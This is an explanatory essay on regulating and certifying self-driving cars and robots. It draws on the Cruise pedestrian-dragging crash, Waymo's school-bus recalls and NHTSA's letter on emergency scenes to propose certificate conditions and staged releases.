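Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. Each authorisation applies to stated locations and circumstances, which are much the same as an ODD, though the Act doesn't use that term. The government must also publish safety principles, aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government planned to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027.

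The Act does not list scenarios or set a coverage figure, so a lot will depend on the principles and the detailed regulations. It does make it an offence to withhold safety information or give false information about safety. This could matter more for rare cases than another test would. A developer that knows its cars fail at police-directed closures and leaves this out of its application risks prosecution, though the offence won't help with situations the developer never thought of.

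China also approves vehicles before sale. In December 2025, its industry ministry conditionally approved the first two Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. One was allowed to drive itself in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing, and the other at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. These narrow limits make the coverage problem much smaller, because a car in a slow queue on a known road meets far fewer kinds of situations than a robotaxi.

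A mandatory national standard, GB 44721, will widen the framework. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it covers Level 3 and also Level 4, where no person has to take over within the ODD. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. For example, it requires a Level 3 car to bring itself to a state of minimum risk if the person in it doesn't take over when asked.

### Robots under machinery law

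Most robots need no approval of this kind. In the European Union, a hospital robot or a pavement delivery robot will fall under Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027. The regulation also relies on self-certification for most machines, which means the manufacturer assesses the machine and signs a declaration of conformity.

For some machines, a *notified body*, an outside organisation designated by a member state, has to take part. These include machines in which a safety function depends on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". For example, a delivery robot would probably need a notified body if it had no laser scanner and relied on a learned camera system to recognise people and decide when to stop. If the robot used machine learning only to plan its route, and a conventional laser scanner stopped it whenever anything came within a metre, the manufacturer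 could assess it alone.

The distinction is sensible because the scanner limits the damage that a bad planner can do, but it doesn't prevent all of it. A scanner that sweeps a flat plane at ankle height will miss a drip line stretched across a hospital corridor at waist height. The planner's training data might also lack drip lines, but no outside body would have to check this, because the law treats the planner as an ordinary component. There is also some doubt about the wording, because a manufacturer might argue that a network that stops learning before sale doesn't evolve afterwards and so falls outside the category.

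The regulation requires a risk assessment that allows for how the machine's behaviour may change. A machine that learns must also stay within its defined task and movement space, which resembles an ODD, and the manufacturer must make it possible to correct the machine's behaviour. However, the regulation does not divide scenarios into normal, critical and failure, as the vehicle regulation does, so a manufacturer can comply without ever listing rare situations as such.

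The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Perlo and colleagues complained in 2025 that the two laws overlap confusingly.

ISO's robot standards offer manufacturers a more detailed way to show that a machine is safe. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and requires measures such as protective stops and limits on speed or force, which work whatever the learned software commands. Force limits help in rare cases because an arm that can't press hard enough to injure a hand is safe in every situation where the danger is pressure, including those nobody imagined. They help much less against other dangers, such as a pan of boiling water that the arm is carrying.

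The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal care robots and comes closer to addressing learned behaviour. If a robot makes its own decisions, its designers must ensure that wrong decisions don't create an unacceptable risk, for instance by improving its sensors or limiting what it may do. The standard has no measure of how many kinds of situation the designers must have considered before they can claim to meet this requirement.

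### A national laboratory or private assessors

Perlo and colleagues reviewed the rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom and found them insufficient for embodied AI. They argue that rules for robots fit poorly with highly autonomous machines that keep learning, because existing safety tests assume that behaviour stays the same. They therefore want governments to require testing and certification by either a national laboratory or private assessors.

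A national laboratory would not depend on developers for its income. It could also collect rare cases from all of them, so that a road closure that one company's cars couldn't handle became a test for the others. But it would have to compete for engineers with companies that can pay much more, and a single laboratory could delay approval for every robot in the country. Private assessors could handle more applications, and different firms might think of different situations to test. But they would have a conflict of interest if developers chose and paid them, as Aurora did with Edge Case.

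Combining the laboratory with private assessors may work better than using either alone. The laboratory could keep the hidden tests and the list of past failures, while private assessors examined each product against them. The laboratory could also repeat a few assessments each year to check whether some assessors pass robots that others would fail.

Both kinds of assessor would need agreed methods, and few exist for robots. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026) grew out of a July 2025 workshop with more than 140 industry representatives. It identifies five gaps in existing standards: data governance and privacy, reliability, workplace safety, interoperability, and certification of quality and performance. It argues that without common standards, buyers can't easily tell whether a robot is ready for use, and suppliers face different requirements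 from every customer.

The fifth gap concerns certification that customers could use when they buy robots. They could require it without legislation. A hospital could refuse to order a robot without a certificate, and if enough hospitals did the same, manufacturers would have little choice but to get their robots certified. A hospital group could start now by agreeing on a list of corridor situations and asking every supplier for results on each.

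A standard written largely by suppliers might leave out the hardest test situations, so buyers, nurses and patients should help write it. Perlo and colleagues also favour industry-led standards, mainly for some clarity until slower legislation arrives. China's industry ministry also set up a committee on standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI in late 2025, and China has since published national standards for several stages of a humanoid robot's life, according to the Singapore white paper.

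### Approval before release or enforcement afterwards

Waymo's record is the best evidence for self-certification with enforcement, because its cars achieved their low injury rate without federal approval of how they drive. Delay can also lead to injuries. By Waymo's own figures, its cars avoid about 155 injury crashes over 50 million miles. If an approval process had kept the fleet off the road for one quarter, and people had driven those miles themselves, those crashes would have happened.

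The calculation depends on knowing that the fleet is safe. A fleet twice as dangerous as human drivers would cause about 190 additional injury crashes over the same distance. Regulators have to decide before they know whether a fleet is safe, and they can't learn much about a new company's cars from Waymo's results. They would at least notice a fleet that bad quickly, so enforcement should stop it long before 50 million miles. A fleet with one dangerous and very rare fault could drive much further before anyone noticed.

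Companies have to report certain crashes to NHTSA. Between June and the end of 2025, it received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving systems that only assist a driver. From June 2025 to July 2026, its follow-up with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. These results show that NHTSA's enforcement responds to problems, but the figures don't measure how many problems it missed.

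Waymo's cars got into trouble at freeway closures again after the June recall, which shows the weakness of relying on recalls. A good assessor might have asked for tests on a wider set of closures before Waymo released the corrected software. The California DMV could restrict the cars quickly because it already had a permit system, but the permit hadn't prevented the incidents.

The case for prior approval is strongest where harm is immediate and the people at risk haven't agreed to it, such as pedestrians or patients in a hospital corridor. The Congressional Research Service reports that safety groups generally want more testing and stricter evaluation before companies put automated vehicles on the road. But there is little evidence that approval would find the missing cases. Europe still has too few driverless vehicles for its crash record to show whether type approval works better, and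 the officials who grant it start from a list that the manufacturer wrote.

Much of the disagreement concerns the power to refuse approval, but a regulator could ask for a list of what was tested without claiming that power. Before release, the developer would publish its categories of situation, the number of tests in each and the categories it had excluded. This would barely delay a good system, and it could apply to robots as well as cars. Police officers who read the list for the robotaxi in the example would probably notice that nobody had tested it with an officer standing in the road.

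## Gaps found after release and conditions on a certificate

Under any approval process, some gaps in the tests show up only once a system is in use. Official documents describe three such gaps in the testing of American robotaxis, involving a pedestrian trapped under a car, stopped school buses, and emergency scenes. These situations range from very rare to routine, so they call for different conditions on a certificate.

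### A pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman who had stopped in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

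*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from reports that Cruise commissioned. The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan. Almost two seconds before they collided, its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision, but it made no allowance for other road users hitting each other. It then lost track of her. The robotaxi would not have hit her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. After the impact, the software classified the frontal collision as a side collision, for which Cruise had programmed the car to pull over. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them.

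Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman (2024) responds in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that pedestrians who are hit and thrown into another lane are quite foreseeable. The exact sequence is rare, but the dragging required only that the car move off with someone underneath, which could happen after many other kinds of crash.

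Driving more miles was not a reliable way to find the fault. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven a little over five million miles in total, so the chance of such a collision by then was between 5% and 39%.

An auditor who only checked the coverage of Cruise's own list would probably have missed the gap too. A hazard analysis would have been more likely to find it. Analysts who ask when "pull over" would be dangerous should think of a person under the car fairly quickly, and engineers can test that case with a dummy on a track. After the crash, Cruise took about three weeks to search its driving data and run the simulations behind its estimate, and it could have done similar work before release.

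Remote staff saw video of the crash within seconds, but the California DMV says it learned of the dragging only later, from another agency. An investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, published by Cruise (2024), found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. Cruise played or tried to play the full video, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. The lawyers found no proof that anyone meant to mislead the regulators. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two crash reports to NHTSA.

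The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise recalled 950 units of its software and changed it so that the car would have stayed still after the crash. The recall did not address the late braking or the failure to anticipate the first collision. Cruise had gone out of business by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, according to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025).

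### Waymo and stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then drove on while its stop arm, the folding sign that tells traffic to wait, was still out. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software could wrongly determine that a waiting car was in the bus's way and move it on.

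Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event, on 22 September. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a media report about a car that drove around a bus in Atlanta, also on 22 September, led the agency to open an investigation in October. In Austin, where some buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles, the school district reported 19 incidents, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models due to possibly not stopping for school buses* (2025). GovTech quotes the district describing a car that passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

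Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after analysing a rise in how often its cars passed stopped buses. The company rolled out a correction between 5 and 17 November, then recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

A category list for American streets would almost certainly include school buses. The gap was in the tests of one release. An auditor who examined the July version could have signed an opinion that was correct then but no longer true in August. Rerunning the school-bus tests on the new release might well have caught the fault, if they included cars approaching from ahead, behind and side streets with other traffic waiting.

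The problem continued after the correction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator, describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus on 12 January 2026 and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The software had stopped the car and sent the right question, so testing it alone would not have revealed this failure.

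### Emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of interference with police, firefighters and ambulances. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. NHTSA called this a functional insufficiency, a term from ISO 21448, and added that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'".

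The record supports NHTSA on this. By summer 2023, San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis that blocked roads or disrupted their work. That August, a Cruise car with a green light failed to yield to a fire truck with its siren on, and the two collided. The DMV then limited the number of cars Cruise could run.

An auditor could have found the gap by asking a fire chief to review the category list. A coverage figure might have looked good despite the gap, because the tag "emergency vehicle" could apply both to an ambulance driving past and to a street with hoses across it, a flare on the ground and a firefighter waving traffic back. A dataset can contain hundreds of examples of the first scene and none of the second.

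The letter did not order a recall. NHTSA said it would schedule meetings with developers by the end of July to hear their solutions. According to Streetsblog USA, the agency announced later that month that it was speeding up work on federal performance standards. The freeway incident in which a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars came four months after the letter. NHTSA gave no counts and named no companies, so outsiders can't calculate how often cars interfere or tell whether any developer has improved.

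Developers will also have to fix this carefully. NHTSA wants the cars to "get out of the way", but a rule for doing so contributed to both of the other failures. Waymo's cars passed school buses because of a feature meant to avoid blocking them. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed its cars to pull over immediately after a crash because people had criticised them for blocking traffic, although the published investigation doesn't give the reason. Developers should therefore test any new rule for clearing a path for ambulances near stopped school buses, and with a dummy under the car.

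### Few incident reports for robots

These cases are unusually well documented because NHTSA requires crash reports and publishes recall documents. Hospital and delivery robots seem to have no comparable public system. An employer may have to report a serious injury at work, but if a robot pulls out a drip line without hurting anyone, the incident may be recorded only in the manufacturer's private log, or not at all.

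The lack of reports makes patterns hard to see. A fault that makes a robot catch a drip line once a year in each of 25 hospitals looks like an isolated mishap at each one until someone collects all 25 reports. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of embodied AI safety, describes fleets of robots that receive updates over the air and share models in the cloud. In such a fleet, one bad update can reach every hospital at about the same time.

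Hospitals could make reporting, like certification, a condition of purchase and send copies of the reports to a shared register, so that the manufacturer isn't the only one with all of them.

### What a certificate can require

A certificate can limit the damage from gaps the auditor didn't find. The wording below is invented for the robotaxi in the earlier example.

| Condition | Possible wording | Why it matters |
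|---|---|---|
| Version | Software version 8.2, with the remote-assistance procedures dated 1 March | A new release or a remote worker can introduce a failure |
| Place and fleet size | Up to 50 cars on the surface streets of one city | Fewer people are exposed to an unknown fault |
| Reporting | The full recording of every injury within 24 hours, including what the car did afterwards | Cruise's early reports left out the dragging |
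| Warning signs | Suspension after ten new hazardous encounters in 90 days, or one passed school bus | Near misses are more common than injuries |
| Expiry | After 12 months or 50 million miles, whichever comes first | Roads, software and fleet size change |
| Re-assessment | All tests rerun on every release | A change in one part can cause a fault in another |

Regulators already impose some of these conditions. The DMV capped Cruise's fleet after the collision with the fire truck. The cap reduced the miles driven, but it didn't prevent a car from dragging a pedestrian six weeks later, because the remaining cars still had the same fault.

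Limits on where and in what conditions a car may drive work better when they are triggered by information from outside the car. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. A certificate could require the company to suspend service on such roads whenever the weather service issues a flood warning, so that the limit doesn't rely on a car recognising the water.

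Reporting rules need precise definitions. Cruise described the October crash as its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles, while NHTSA later counted three collisions with pedestrians that caused injuries. The two counts may cover different vehicles or periods, but readers can't tell. NHTSA and Cruise later agreed to a consent order over the company's incomplete crash reports. According to the Products Liability Law Reporter, Cruise had to pay $1.5 million, submit a plan for better reporting, and meet NHTSA every quarter for at least two years. An authority could require regular reports and quarterly meetings from the day of release instead of after a failure.

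The authority should also hear directly from people outside the company. The Austin school district had its own cameras, so it didn't depend on Waymo to know how often Waymo's cars passed its buses. Fire services and hospital nurses could report in the same way. Outside reports matter most for faults that the machine can't detect and so won't log.

Warning signs should be based on failures per relevant encounter as well as per mile. At the rate NHTSA gives, Waymo's fleet drove about 16 million miles between the first known event and the end of the correction. It received 12 citations, or one per 1.3 million miles. Most of those miles involved no stopped school bus, so this rate doesn't measure how often the cars failed when they met one. If they met 1,000 stopped buses in that time (an invented figure) and passed 12, they failed more than 1% of the time.

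An expiry date requires the developer to show that the certificate should continue, rather than requiring the authority to prove that it should end. A mileage limit makes reviews more frequent as a fleet grows. At 100 miles a day per car, 50 cars would drive 1.8 million miles in a year, so their certificate would last the full 12 months. A fleet of 5,000 would reach 50 million miles in 100 days.

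Re-assessment after updates is the hardest condition to get right. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse after a material change, but it isn't always obvious which changes are material. Waymo's August release altered the prediction software, and the fault appeared in an existing feature for priority vehicles. A rule that required tests of only the altered part could have missed it. Rerunning simulated tests mostly takes computing time, so developers could rerun all of them for every release, with an auditor checking a sample of the results. Physical tests and a review of the category list could wait for larger changes or the expiry date.

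The rules also need an exception for urgent repairs. Waymo began installing its school-bus correction six days after deciding to release it. If an auditor had needed three months to approve the change, the cars would have kept passing buses, or the company would have had to take them off the road. A certificate could let a company release an urgent correction once the simulated tests are complete, with the audit to follow within a month. Until the correction is ready, the authority could restrict driving during the hours when school buses run.

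The certificate should also cover remote assistance. Streetsblog USA proposes that regulators know which actions a remote helper may authorise, how the company logs them and how quickly it can withdraw the authority. For school buses, a simple rule would let a remote worker tell a car to stay stopped, but not to pass while the car's cameras show an extended stop arm.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can start with a small fleet and enlarge it only if the results are good enough. Suppose each car drives 100 miles a day, the fleet meets one new hazardous situation per 100,000 miles, and 2% of those encounters injure someone. With 50 cars, the expected number of injuries in 90 days is

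$$50 \times 100 \times 90 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 0.02 = 0.09.$$

| Cars | Miles in 90 days | New hazardous encounters | Expected injuries | Chance of at least one injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 450,000 | 4.5 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 500 | 4.5 million | 45 | 0.9 | 59% |
| 5,000 | 45 million | 450 | 9 | over 99.9% |

A fleet of 50 has a 91% chance of injuring nobody in this way over 90 days, so a clean injury record for that period is very weak evidence that the fleet is safe to expand. But the fleet has a 99% chance of at least one new hazardous encounter. If engineers notice these encounters, they can study them and repair the software before the fleet grows.

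If repairs halve the rate after each stage, the 500-car stage would have 0.45 expected injuries and the 5,000-car stage 2.25. The total for all three stages would be about 2.8, compared with 9 if the developer had released all 5,000 cars on the first day and run them for 90 days. This benefit depends on the repairs working. If the new situations come from many very rare kinds, as in the world with 100,000 kinds of surprise, the rate would hardly fall. The developer should be able to see this before adding more cars, because few situations would repeat.

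The certificate's threshold of ten new hazards can also miss a fleet that meets them more often than expected. A fleet that meets 4.5 on average has only a 2% chance of reaching ten by bad luck. If the true rate is three times as high, the chance is 86%, and the authority would probably catch the problem. If the rate is only twice as high, the chance is 41%. With a longer first stage, the authority could detect smaller differences.

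Even a long first stage would miss the rarest faults. Fifty cars would take five and a half years to drive 10 million miles, the shorter of Cruise's two estimates of the distance between occurrences of its fault. At the rate Waymo's fleet received citations for passing school buses, the same fifty cars would have had about a 71% chance of getting none in 90 days. Two days of track tests with a parked school bus would have been much more informative.

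Starting small, like a slow approval process, can lead to more injuries if the cars are already safer than human drivers. At Waymo's rates, the injury crashes avoided would far outnumber the nine injuries in the example, but a new company can't yet show that its cars are as safe.

An established company can avoid most of this loss by staging its updates. It can install a new version in 50 of its 5,000 cars and keep the old one in the rest, so passengers lose no rides. It can also compare the two versions on the same streets in the same weather. Staging would be a poor choice only when the old version has a serious fault that the new one corrects.

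### Testing on the public

People who cross the street in front of the first 50 cars haven't agreed to take part in a test, and some may be hurt by a fault the company was hoping to discover. In its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), the NTSB drew on its investigation of the first fatal crash of a developmental self-driving test vehicle, in Tempe, Arizona, to argue that developers, operators and governments must all help make such testing safe.

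Supporters of staged release reply that no test before release finds every fault, so every release exposes the public to some unknown faults, and the choice is whether to expose a few people or many. Koopman, a persistent critic of the industry, accepts that another major crash is inevitable and that a crash alone is no reason to stop developing the technology. He also argues that Cruise removed safety drivers from its cars too early, apparently for business and publicity reasons, after many incidents with emergency services had given it ample warning.

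The reply is convincing for faults that nobody could reasonably have listed, but it is weak for the three cases here. Firefighters had complained for months before the Cruise crash and for years before NHTSA's letter, school buses are in the traffic code, and an analyst could have thought of a person under the car without fieldwork. An authority should allow a first stage on public streets only after the developer has done the work that can be done without involving the public and has published the categories it could not test.

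A certificate could also require a safety driver in each car during the first stage. Koopman thinks a safety driver could have prevented the dragging and might have slowed the car before it hit the woman. With three shifts a day, 50 cars need about 150 drivers and 5,000 cars would need 15,000, so the precaution is affordable in the first stage, when the least is known about the system. Safety drivers do not prevent every crash, since the test car in Tempe had one on board.
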